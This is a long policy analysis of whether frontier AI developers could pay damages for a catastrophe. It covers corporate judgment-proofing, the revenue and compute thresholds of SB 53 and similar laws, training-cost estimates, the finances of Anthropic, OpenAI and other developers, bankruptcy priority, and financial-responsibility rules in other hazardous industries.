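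The extra pollution seems to have come from plants taking less care. Affected plants made roughly 15 to 17 percent fewer process improvements to prevent pollution, while their output and employment did not measurably change. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, as the theory predicts, since a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, which makes a regional trend a less likely explanation.

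The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern. Nearly 85 percent of the observations show no ground emissions, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. They report that adding 1,000 pounds instead makes no material difference, but using another common statistical model changes the estimate substantially.

In 2008, by contrast, the *Apex Oil* court decision made it harder for companies to escape some cleanup obligations through bankruptcy. This left more of the cost with their lenders, who then had a reason to push for more care. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that borrowing became more expensive for exposed companies after the ruling and that pollution fell at those close to bankruptcy.

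Evidence from state laws also suggests that liability can reduce accidents even when some firms are partly sheltered from it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared states with different cleanup laws and found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. The effect varied with firm size, and small firms may have specialized in riskier processes.

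This evidence all concerns pollution, which regulators had measured for years and which cost an average of $43 million to clean up at the most serious sites. It supports the model's prediction that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they cause, but it provides little evidence of how strongly an AI developer would respond to a risk that is rare, enormous, and hard to estimate.

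### Keeping assets out of reach

The model treats A as fixed, but firms can choose it, for example by moving dangerous work into a small company with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that this is especially tempting when a hazard takes decades to cause disease, because the small company may have closed by the time anyone sues. They studied the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when changes in liability rules increased the incentive to split off hazardous work. Using regressions, they found that more small firms entered hazardous sectors as exposure to liability grew.

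That fits their explanation but does not prove it, because new firms can enter for ordinary competitive reasons when liability increases, even if all of them are solvent. Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability had not necessarily increased the number of small firms, even if those firms had moved into riskier work.

A company can also keep running a risky business while arranging for someone else to own its assets. The law professor Lynn LoPucki describes several ways to do this in *The Death of Liability* (1996). He compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot.

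The simplest method is secured debt. If a company has pledged property worth $100 for a $120 loan, the lender has first claim on all of the property, so accident victims get nothing even if they win in court. The company can keep using the property as long as the lender cooperates.

Larger groups can use subsidiaries to help keep assets from the people they injure. In LoPucki's example, Operations, Inc. makes and sells the products, so injured customers will sue it. It sells the right to collect what its customers owe to a subsidiary, Finance, Inc., which pays with a bank loan. Operations then passes the spare cash to its shareholders. The victims can take Operations' shares in Finance, but if Finance is liquidated, its bank gets paid before its shareholders.

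A third method is securitization, in which the firm sells its assets to outside investors and pays to keep using them. LoPucki imagines an oil company, "Zero-Asset Exxon", that sells everything it owns this way and distributes the proceeds as dividends. The company runs the same business as before but has nothing a court could seize.

Courts sometimes disregard the boundary between a parent and its subsidiary, but LoPucki thinks a careful company faces little risk of this. He cites a study of published opinions that found courts did so in only about 26 percent of tort cases involving corporate groups. Underfunding a subsidiary is almost never enough on its own to persuade a court.

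LoPucki predicted that cheaper computerized record-keeping would make these arrangements so common that liability would disappear. The law professor James White replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* that company balance sheets showed little sign of the trend. Schwarcz argued in *The inherent irrationality of judgment proofing* that the strategy usually makes no economic sense. One practical difficulty is that a company selling its assets receives cash, which victims can also reach until the company pays it out. Suppliers and lenders who see it paying everything out will want better terms or a guarantee.

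LoPucki's prediction was too strong, since large companies still pay large judgments and settlements three decades later. But his examples show why a corporate group's size can be a poor guide to how much victims could collect. Under SB 53, a laboratory organized like Operations, Inc. could exceed the revenue threshold through its affiliates' sales while owning almost nothing that a court could seize.

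## Does passing a threshold show that a developer can pay?

A developer can exceed a frontier threshold and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, even if it has hidden no assets. The thresholds measure the previous year's revenue or the money spent on training, and that money may be gone by the time victims sue.

### What revenue leaves behind

SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic when property damage exceeds $1 billion. A developer just over the revenue threshold, with annual revenue of $510 million, would need about two years of its entire revenue to pay for $1 billion of damage, leaving nothing for staff or computing. If it kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, saving that much would take almost 20 years.

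Many AI developers keep much less than that. AI companies spend most of their money on computing, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Much of this spending goes to renting machines from cloud companies. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AI laboratories signing four- or five-year contracts for clusters that can hold tens of thousands of chips. Victims of an accident could not seize the chips, because the cloud company owns them. If the laboratory went bankrupt partway through the contract, the cloud company could also claim for the unpaid years.

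Suppose the developer with $510 million in revenue has $700 million in the bank and owes $400 million to a secured lender. That leaves $300 million for other creditors. Victims claim $1 billion and the cloud company claims $500 million, so each gets 20 cents on the dollar and the victims collect $200 million. The cloud company's claim would be smaller in a chip shortage like that of 2026, because it could rent the chips to someone else, and could be larger in a glut.

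Cloud companies and their lenders don't seem to treat an AI lab's revenue as proof that it can pay. SemiAnalysis reports that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon often signs the cloud company's contract in the lab's place and resells the computing power to the lab. The cloud company can then borrow on better terms because its customer has a top credit rating.

Revenue is some evidence of ability to pay. A company with steady sales can borrow against them or sell new shares, so it can pay a settlement larger than its cash reserves. But lenders and investors provide this money because they expect future sales, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Revenue is therefore better evidence that a developer can settle a copyright case than that it can compensate the victims of a catastrophe caused by its model.

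Revenue can also arrive before a company has had time to build up reserves. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, staff at the venture capital firm a16z mention a small company whose sales reached a rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months, and worry that it would face the same compliance duties as Google. A company that young may not own enough to compensate victims.

### The price of 10^26 operations

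A compute threshold shows that a developer once had enough money, or credit, for a large training run. How much depends on a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × hourly price

Chip speed here means operations per hour. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a run might achieve 40 percent of that speed, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 each.

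Actual rental prices have changed a lot. The table applies the same formula to prices from two sources, the market index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and the median posted price for reserved chips in Sarı (2026), *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The newer B200 and B300 chips do roughly 2.3 times as many operations a second as the H100, so they need about 31 million chip-hours.

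| Chip and date | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, late 2023 (market index) | $6.62 | $465 million |
| H100, March 2026 (market index) | $2.80 | $197 million |
| B200, April 2026 (market index) | $3.68 | $114 million |
| H100, November 2026 (reserved) | $3.26 | $229 million |
| B300, November 2026 (reserved) | $5.02 | $155 million |

On the market index, the cost of crossing the threshold with a leading chip fell by about three-quarters in two and a half years, though not steadily. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. This raised the cost of the run from $119 million to $165 million. For those few months, crossing the threshold suggested a slightly richer developer, but only because AI companies were bidding against each other for chips.

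Over a longer period, better chips should lower the cost again. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. That figure is for buying chips, and rents can depart from that trend for years, as they did in 2026. If rents followed it, a run that costs $155 million today would cost about $47 million in three years and $21 million in five.

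Developers can also save money by training with less precise numbers. The B300 does about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and SB 53 counts operations the same way at either precision. If utilization stayed the same, the run would cost about $77 million at 8-bit precision.

Even the highest figure in the table is less than half of $1 billion, and the developer has already spent that money. The developer still has the trained model, which could be worth a great deal in an ordinary bankruptcy. But a buyer might not want a model that had just caused a disaster, and a developer that had published the model for anyone to download would have little left to sell.

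The cost of the final training run understates what developers spend. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want regulators to also count failed attempts, data preparation and other models used in development. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of a second model that helped train it. Fuller accounting would show that a developer had raised more money but had also spent more.

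### How many models will cross

When the 10^26 figure first appeared in American policy, no known model had reached it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to reach it in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That study projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

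*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a different method and projects 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It also projects that a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

These are counts of models, and one company may release several. Outsiders also have to guess many of the inputs. When a developer has not published enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores. As of 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful".

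The projections matter here because the newcomers are likely to be companies with much less money, which can reach the fixed threshold as the leading developers move further past it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has frontier training compute growing fivefold a year and training costs growing 3.5-fold. In the conversation that a16z published, one of its investors says that a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, which is close to the price of the run.

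Such a company would exceed the compute threshold but probably not the revenue threshold. The argument that the laws select solvent developers therefore depends on the revenue threshold, and increasingly so each year.

### Where real developers fall

The next table sorts some developers by whether SB 53's full duties apply to them and whether they could probably pay $1 billion. New York and Illinois use essentially the same thresholds as SB 53.

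| | Could probably pay $1 billion | Probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Full duties** | Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | No clear case so far |
| **Lighter duties or none** | Safe Superintelligence, if it has not spent its funding | Z.ai, when it went public |

The think tank Brookings estimates that roughly five to eight companies have full duties and names the five in the top row. For a $1 billion loss, these five make the thresholds look like a decent screen for ability to pay, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement supports that view. But all five have revenue far above the $500 million threshold, so they are poor evidence about a developer that has only just crossed it. If the loss were tens of billions of dollars, Google would still look able to pay, but it is doubtful that OpenAI or Anthropic could.

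The empty cell may not stay empty. A startup with $510 million in sales, large debts and a model above 10^26 would belong there.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the opposite case. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Its revenue is too low for the full duties to apply, whatever models it trains, but it may have had more cash than many companies with large sales. Investors gave it that money for research, so its ability to pay shrinks as it spends the money.

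Z.ai, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. It raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, after a year of sales far below $500 million.

**Affiliates.** When xAI released Grok 3, its own sales were modest, but Musk also controlled SpaceX, which had billions of dollars in revenue. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so if the law had been in force, xAI would have had the full duties from the start. But SpaceX, which has since merged with xAI, would not normally have owed anything to people xAI harmed.

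Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. Collecting money from a foreign developer is harder. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is much richer than most American startups, but Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments, so victims might be able to collect only from assets it owns outside China.

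**Open-weight developers.** Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the part of the model in use at any moment, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By this estimate, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

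*DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. It would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly 22 times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on, so it is very probably below the threshold too. DeepSeek released it under the MIT license, which disclaims liability. The disclaimer may not bind someone who never accepted the license, but that person could still recover only what DeepSeek can pay. Revenue is also a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because millions of people can use it without paying its developer.

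**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The March 2026 amendments removed this provision, according to Maldonado. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold cut, a developer could get the abilities of a $155 million model for about $15 million at the November 2026 price for a B300.

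A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is harder to classify. Under SB 53, a model's computing total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But AGORA's copy of the text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing. On a natural reading, a startup that made small changes to another company's frontier model would not qualify.

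### Exempting the firms that cannot pay

A financial responsibility rule bars firms from operating if they cannot pay for the harm they might cause. The revenue thresholds instead allow developers with revenue below them to keep operating, with fewer requirements to meet.

Paying shareholders or buying insurance can change how much victims could collect from a developer without changing its legal duties. If a developer with $600 million in revenue paid out all its spare cash to shareholders, victims could collect much less. If it instead bought $5 billion of liability insurance, they could collect much more.

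Now suppose that its customers leave and revenue falls to $400 million. SB 53's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so the developer would lose its full duties the year after. It would no longer have to maintain a published safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Its duties would shrink when it had less to lose and therefore less reason to take care.

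The law's process for revising the thresholds would not fix this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, so that the "large" category covers "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These factors do not mention assets or insurance.

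The EU is a partial exception because its duties for the most capable models do not depend on revenue. At the B300 price above, 10^25 operations cost about $15 million, so these duties can apply to developers with quite little money. But the EU does not require these developers to prove they have funds.

### Do poorer developers cause smaller disasters?

Exempting poor developers does little damage, however, if potential harm shrinks along with assets. Victims need a developer to be able to pay only for the harm it might cause, and a small developer with a weak model may not be able to cause much. SB 53's findings take roughly this view. The legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future" and might then need new legislation.

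Some recent evidence supports the reply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considers probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI found the model "significantly less capable" at hacking "than the strongest closed U.S. models", whose developers keep the weights private.

But the gap is short. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two estimates are too close to show whether the gap is still shrinking.

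Capable models have also become very cheap to use. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a July 2026 version of DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model tied Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on a broad index of useful tasks, while costing about three cents a task. It places Moonshot's Kimi K3 well ahead of both. More training compute also doesn't reliably produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, though it was trained on more data than any earlier model.

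A lag of several months helps defenders, who can use the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses first. Some defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. It also describes the objection that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week.

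Smaller developers may also do less to prevent misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot take them back.

The reply is therefore strongest for disasters that only the newest models could cause. It is weaker for a $1 billion loss, because that threshold is fixed while cheap models improve. If a closed model becomes able to cause such a loss in January, a developer exempt from the full duties may publish a similar model by the summer. In Z.ai's case, the exemption is harmless only if Z.ai could pay for the worst harm GLM-5.2 could cause. The money from its stock market listing alone would cover a little over half of the smallest property loss that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe.

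## Could today's leading developers pay for a catastrophe?

In mid-2025, a $20 billion judgment might well have bankrupted Anthropic. By late November 2026, the company could have paid it in cash and had roughly $220 billion left. OpenAI and SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, have also raised enough to improve their ability to pay. A $200 billion judgment, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina's damage in today's prices, would be much harder for all three to pay.

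### The $20 billion test

The $20 billion figure comes from Trout, who works in AI insurance. To identify judgment-proof frontier developers without guessing how large an AI catastrophe might be, he looked at how much liability cover the biggest corporate buyers hold. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies hold several, and he puts the highest totals at no more than $20 billion. His test therefore uses the limit of what insurers sell, which could be far below the harm a frontier model might do.

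The large technology companies passed easily. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and stock market values in the low trillions. Trout thought any one of these facts was nearly enough to show that a company could pay for a catastrophe.

Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would plausibly bankrupt most of the startups, leaving victims with partial payment. Imbue had annualized revenue of less than $10 million, Mistral about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. He made a possible exception for Anthropic, which then had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and might have been able to raise more money if its investors stayed confident. He was similarly unsure about OpenAI, which probably lacked the cash and whose backers could have responded to a disaster by either investing more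 or trying to withdraw.

He rated xAI as considerably safer because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it, and because it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 chips, an asset of roughly $4 billion if xAI owned them. But the chips would have covered only a fifth of the judgment, and limited liability protects Musk like any other shareholder, so xAI passed only on the assumption that Musk would choose to pay.

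Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is probably not the industry's most important distortion. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. He may be right, but victims of a catastrophe would still need compensation.

### Anthropic's accounts

Companies must disclose their finances before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is therefore the most detailed account so far of a frontier AI startup's finances.

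In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss involved very little cash. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

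The notes also matter to victims because noteholders are creditors who compete with them for the company's assets, while shareholders are paid only after them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes already converted into shares for practical purposes. If so, a large group of investors would be paid after victims instead of competing with them.

Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion. A later figure, $146.6 billion at the end of September, includes a credit line. The credit line should not count toward what Anthropic could pay victims, because drawing on it creates an equal debt and the lender may refuse to advance the money after a disaster.

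On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering and a further $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Added to Tully's figure, this makes about $240 billion before fees.

Most of that money is already committed. The prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. About 70 percent of that value is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the machines. Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments in the first version of the filing at roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing and gave a total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, which Rijo says stretch over about two decades. Google's cloud business alone is due $121.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion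 in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

Spread evenly over 20 years, $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic can afford that while it sells $17 billion of services a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, but it would struggle if customers left after an accident. Suppose it paid a $200 billion judgment from its $240 billion and then lost half its revenue. Its third-quarter operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in non-cash expenses. If spending stayed at that level, the company would lose about $7 billion in cash a quarter, and the remaining $40 billion would last less than a year and a half.

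### The other developers

OpenAI has less money and spends it faster. In February it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, after losing $10.1 billion in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

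OpenAI does not publish its cash balance. If investors have paid all $110 billion, and the adjusted losses are close to the cash it used, OpenAI had about $89 billion left at the end of September. It reportedly raised $11 billion more in November, but two more months of losses would have used up much of that. As a rough guess, it has about $90 billion, or less if investors are paying in installments.

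*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt as of June 2026. This helps victims, because no lender had a claim ahead of theirs. But OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million a quarter, and it mostly uses other companies' buildings and machines, so once its cash was gone, creditors would find little else to seize.

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). It also owns rockets, satellites and data centers, but few buyers could use a launch site. Tully describes the company's capital spending as "mushrooming". Victims of an xAI model might be unable to reach SpaceX's assets if the group keeps its AI work in a separate subsidiary.

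Google and Meta can rely on profits from advertising. At the end of 2024, the assets of Alphabet, Google's parent, exceeded its liabilities by about $325 billion, and Meta's by about $183 billion. Their profits that year were about $100 billion and $62 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have equaled about ten weeks of profit for Alphabet and about four months for Meta. Their customers would also have less reason to leave than a startup's, because an advertiser can keep buying search ads from a company whose AI model has caused a disaster.

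Smaller developers have far less, even Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. Investors valued Mistral at around $6 billion in mid-2025, but that was based on its expected future. At its rate of sales then, Mistral would have needed more than 30 years to bring in $1 billion.

### Who gets paid first

If a developer cannot pay everyone, American bankruptcy law sets the order of payment:

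1. Secured lenders, up to the value of the property pledged to them.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees and the bills of suppliers who keep the business running after it files.
3. Certain other claims, such as some unpaid wages and taxes.
4. Ordinary unsecured creditors.
5. Shareholders.

Accident victims are normally in the fourth group, however badly hurt they are, along with suppliers whose contracts the developer has broken. A court may also want to keep the developer running, because a working business is worth more than a closed one. The developer would then need computing power every day, and the cloud companies' new bills would rank second, ahead of the victims' claims.

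Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty, as it tells investors, to balance shareholders' interests against those of people the company's conduct materially affects. This duty might make the board more willing to settle, but only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and it does not give victims priority over other creditors.

The suppliers' claims could be very large if they couldn't rent much of the capacity to other customers. The table shows what victims would collect if Anthropic went bankrupt with $240 billion, no secured debt and no legal costs. It includes only the $441 billion of non-cancellable contracts.

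| Suppliers' claims | Victims collect on $200 billion | Victims collect on $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the contracts ($110 billion) | $155 billion | $216 billion |
| Half ($221 billion) | $114 billion | $197 billion |
| All ($441 billion) | $75 billion | $167 billion |

In the worst case, victims owed $200 billion would get about 37 cents on the dollar from a company that had more than $200 billion in the bank. This case is more likely than it looks, because a catastrophe could scare customers away from AI or lead governments to restrict it. Suppliers would then have machines nobody wanted to rent, so their claims would be largest at the same time as the victims' claims.

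Some of the machines Anthropic uses belong to companies that exist only to own them. *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record*, published by the investment platform Augment, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If the deal went ahead as described, Anthropic would not own those chips, so victims with a claim against it could no more seize them than they could seize a cloud company's.

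This may change as Anthropic starts to buy more of its own chips. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost. Victims can claim chips that a developer owns and has not pledged to a lender. But the developer will have spent cash on them, and used chips lose value quickly.

The remaining assets are mostly knowledge. Trout points out that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a failed developer's researchers could leave within days. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board removed Altman. Creditors would still own the models, but anyone who bought one would have to work out whether it was safe to use.

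### What a valuation is worth after a disaster

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That figure is the total price of its shares, which belong to shareholders. A company can turn such value into money for victims only by selling new shares or borrowing against its prospects.

Whether investors would buy new shares depends on what the business would be worth after the accident. Suppose OpenAI has $90 billion and owes victims $200 billion, leaving it $110 billion short. If investors think the business would then be worth $300 billion, they can put in the $110 billion in exchange for a little over a third of the company, a stake worth what they paid. The victims are paid in full, though the old shareholders lose a great deal.

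If the business would be worth only $80 billion, investors who put in $110 billion would lose $30 billion even if they got the whole company, so no deal is possible. The victims and OpenAI's other creditors would then share the $90 billion and whatever the business sells for.

OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November, so in this example the business could lose about nine-tenths of its value before a rescue stopped making sense. However, rescuers would also have to cover OpenAI's losses of more than $10 billion a quarter. Most of its value also comes from hopes about future AI products, and a disaster caused by one of its models would directly undermine those hopes.

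OpenAI's latest fundraising gives some idea of how investors behave in ordinary times. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that it wanted $20 billion in total and extended the round in early December. It was trying to sell about 1.6 percent of itself. Presumably it could have sold the shares faster at a lower price, and Anthropic had raised far more in November. But a developer facing a judgment would have to sell much more stock, quickly, to investors who had just seen its model cause a catastrophe.

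### Who might rescue a developer

Some investors would have reasons to help beyond the value of their shares. The seven companies in Anthropic's private share sale all make or run AI hardware. Google owns shares in Anthropic, competes with it, and expects $121.3 billion in cloud payments from it. Letting Anthropic fail could cost Google more than contributing to a rescue. Amazon and Nvidia have similar reasons to support OpenAI, since they also sell it computing.

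These suppliers are less likely to rescue a developer if the accident damages the whole industry. Nvidia's share price depends on demand for AI chips. If that demand collapsed, Nvidia would have less money to offer and less reason to save a customer.

The government might also step in, especially if hospitals, banks and public agencies relied on the developer's models. But it could rescue the developer without paying the victims. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury financed a new company that bought the good assets and kept making cars. People already injured in accidents generally had to claim against what was left of the old company, alongside its bondholders. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund, which paid victims about $7 billion.

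A developer would do best if it were treated as the airlines were, with taxpayers paying the victims and shareholders keeping the company. Trout calls the effect of expecting such help "charity hazard". It weakens the incentive to take care, just as a lack of assets does. In the earlier example, a firm with $50 billion in assets spends $230 million a year on care. If it expected the state to pay everything above $10 billion, it would spend $69 million, the same as a firm with only $10 billion in assets.

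A government could avoid this by paying victims and taking the company from its shareholders, who would then lose as much as in a bankruptcy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists nationalization as a risk in its prospectus. Anthropic also warns there that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would leave the state as the obvious source of money.

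We can't be confident that the government would rescue a developer. The US Department of War has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court panel upheld the designation in September 2026. The president had also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, so he might not want to rescue Anthropic.

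### Which developers are judgment-proof

In the table below, "can pay" means a developer could pay from its own cash and profits, over a few years if necessary. "Needs rescue" means it could pay in full only if its business survived the accident well enough to attract new money, or if someone chose to help. Developers with neither label are judgment-proof at that size of harm. Each verdict assumes the company with the money is the one liable for the harm.

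| Developer | $1 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay | Needs rescue |
| Meta | Can pay | Can pay | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof |
| Anthropic | Can pay | Can pay | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Can pay | Probably can pay | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof |
| OpenAI | Can pay | Probably can pay | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof |
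| Safe Superintelligence | Can pay, if it has not spent its funding | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof |
| Mistral, Cohere | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof |
| Z.ai, when it went public | Needs rescue | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof |

The verdicts in the $200 billion column are the least certain. Meta and Anthropic get the same one, but Meta is in a better position to pay. Investors valued the two companies at nearly the same amount in November 2026, but much more of Meta's value comes from a business that an AI accident might not damage. Meta could probably borrow most of the money against its advertising profits. Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash, but everything it sells depends on people trusting its models.

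Google could in principle pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because its shares have been worth well over that. But it would have to keep much of its value after causing one of the worst disasters in history, and paying out of profits would probably take decades. Anthropic could pay the same sum only if its business were still worth $760 billion after the accident, which is about 60 percent of what investors paid for it at the listing, excluding its cash. Covid-19 cost the world many trillions of dollars, so the damage from a pandemic that began with an AI model's help could exceed what any developer has.

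A developer's ability to pay could also change before victims collected anything. Large injury cases can take years to reach a final judgment, and Anthropic raised its money to spend on computing. If it spends the $240 billion on leased machines and its revenue stops growing, it could be unable to pay even a $20 billion judgment in 2030 for an accident in 2026.

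## How do other hazardous industries make firms prove they can pay?

Before starting work, firms in many hazardous industries must show that they could pay for an accident. American regulators require this for oil tankers, offshore platforms, rocket launches, hazardous waste sites, coal mines and interstate trucks. These financial responsibility rules are meant to protect victims from a company that has money today but may have none by the time they win in court. Their record is mixed. A bonding rule in Texas drove some of the dirtiest oil producers out of business and probably cut pollution. But most of the rules require too little money to cover a disaster, and some of the promises to pay turned out to be weak.

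### The forms of proof

Most of these rules let the firm choose among several instruments.

| Instrument | How it works | Who bears the loss if the firm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | An insurer pays claims in return for a premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Surety bond | A surety company promises to pay if the firm does not, then seeks repayment from the firm | The surety company, up to the bond amount |
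| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay on demand, then seeks repayment from the firm | The bank, up to the stated amount |
| Trust fund | The firm hands money to a trustee in advance | Nobody, as long as the fund is large enough |
| Parent guarantee | The firm's parent company promises to pay | The parent, unless it fails too |
| Financial test | The firm shows that it is rich enough to pay by itself | Victims or taxpayers |

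Suppose a firm goes bankrupt owing the state $10 million for a cleanup, and its ordinary creditors get 20 cents on the dollar. If a trust fund holds the full $10 million, the state can pay for the cleanup. If the firm has a surety bond, the surety company pays the $10 million, recovers $2 million from the bankrupt firm and loses the other $8 million. If the firm has only passed a financial test, the state gets $2 million.

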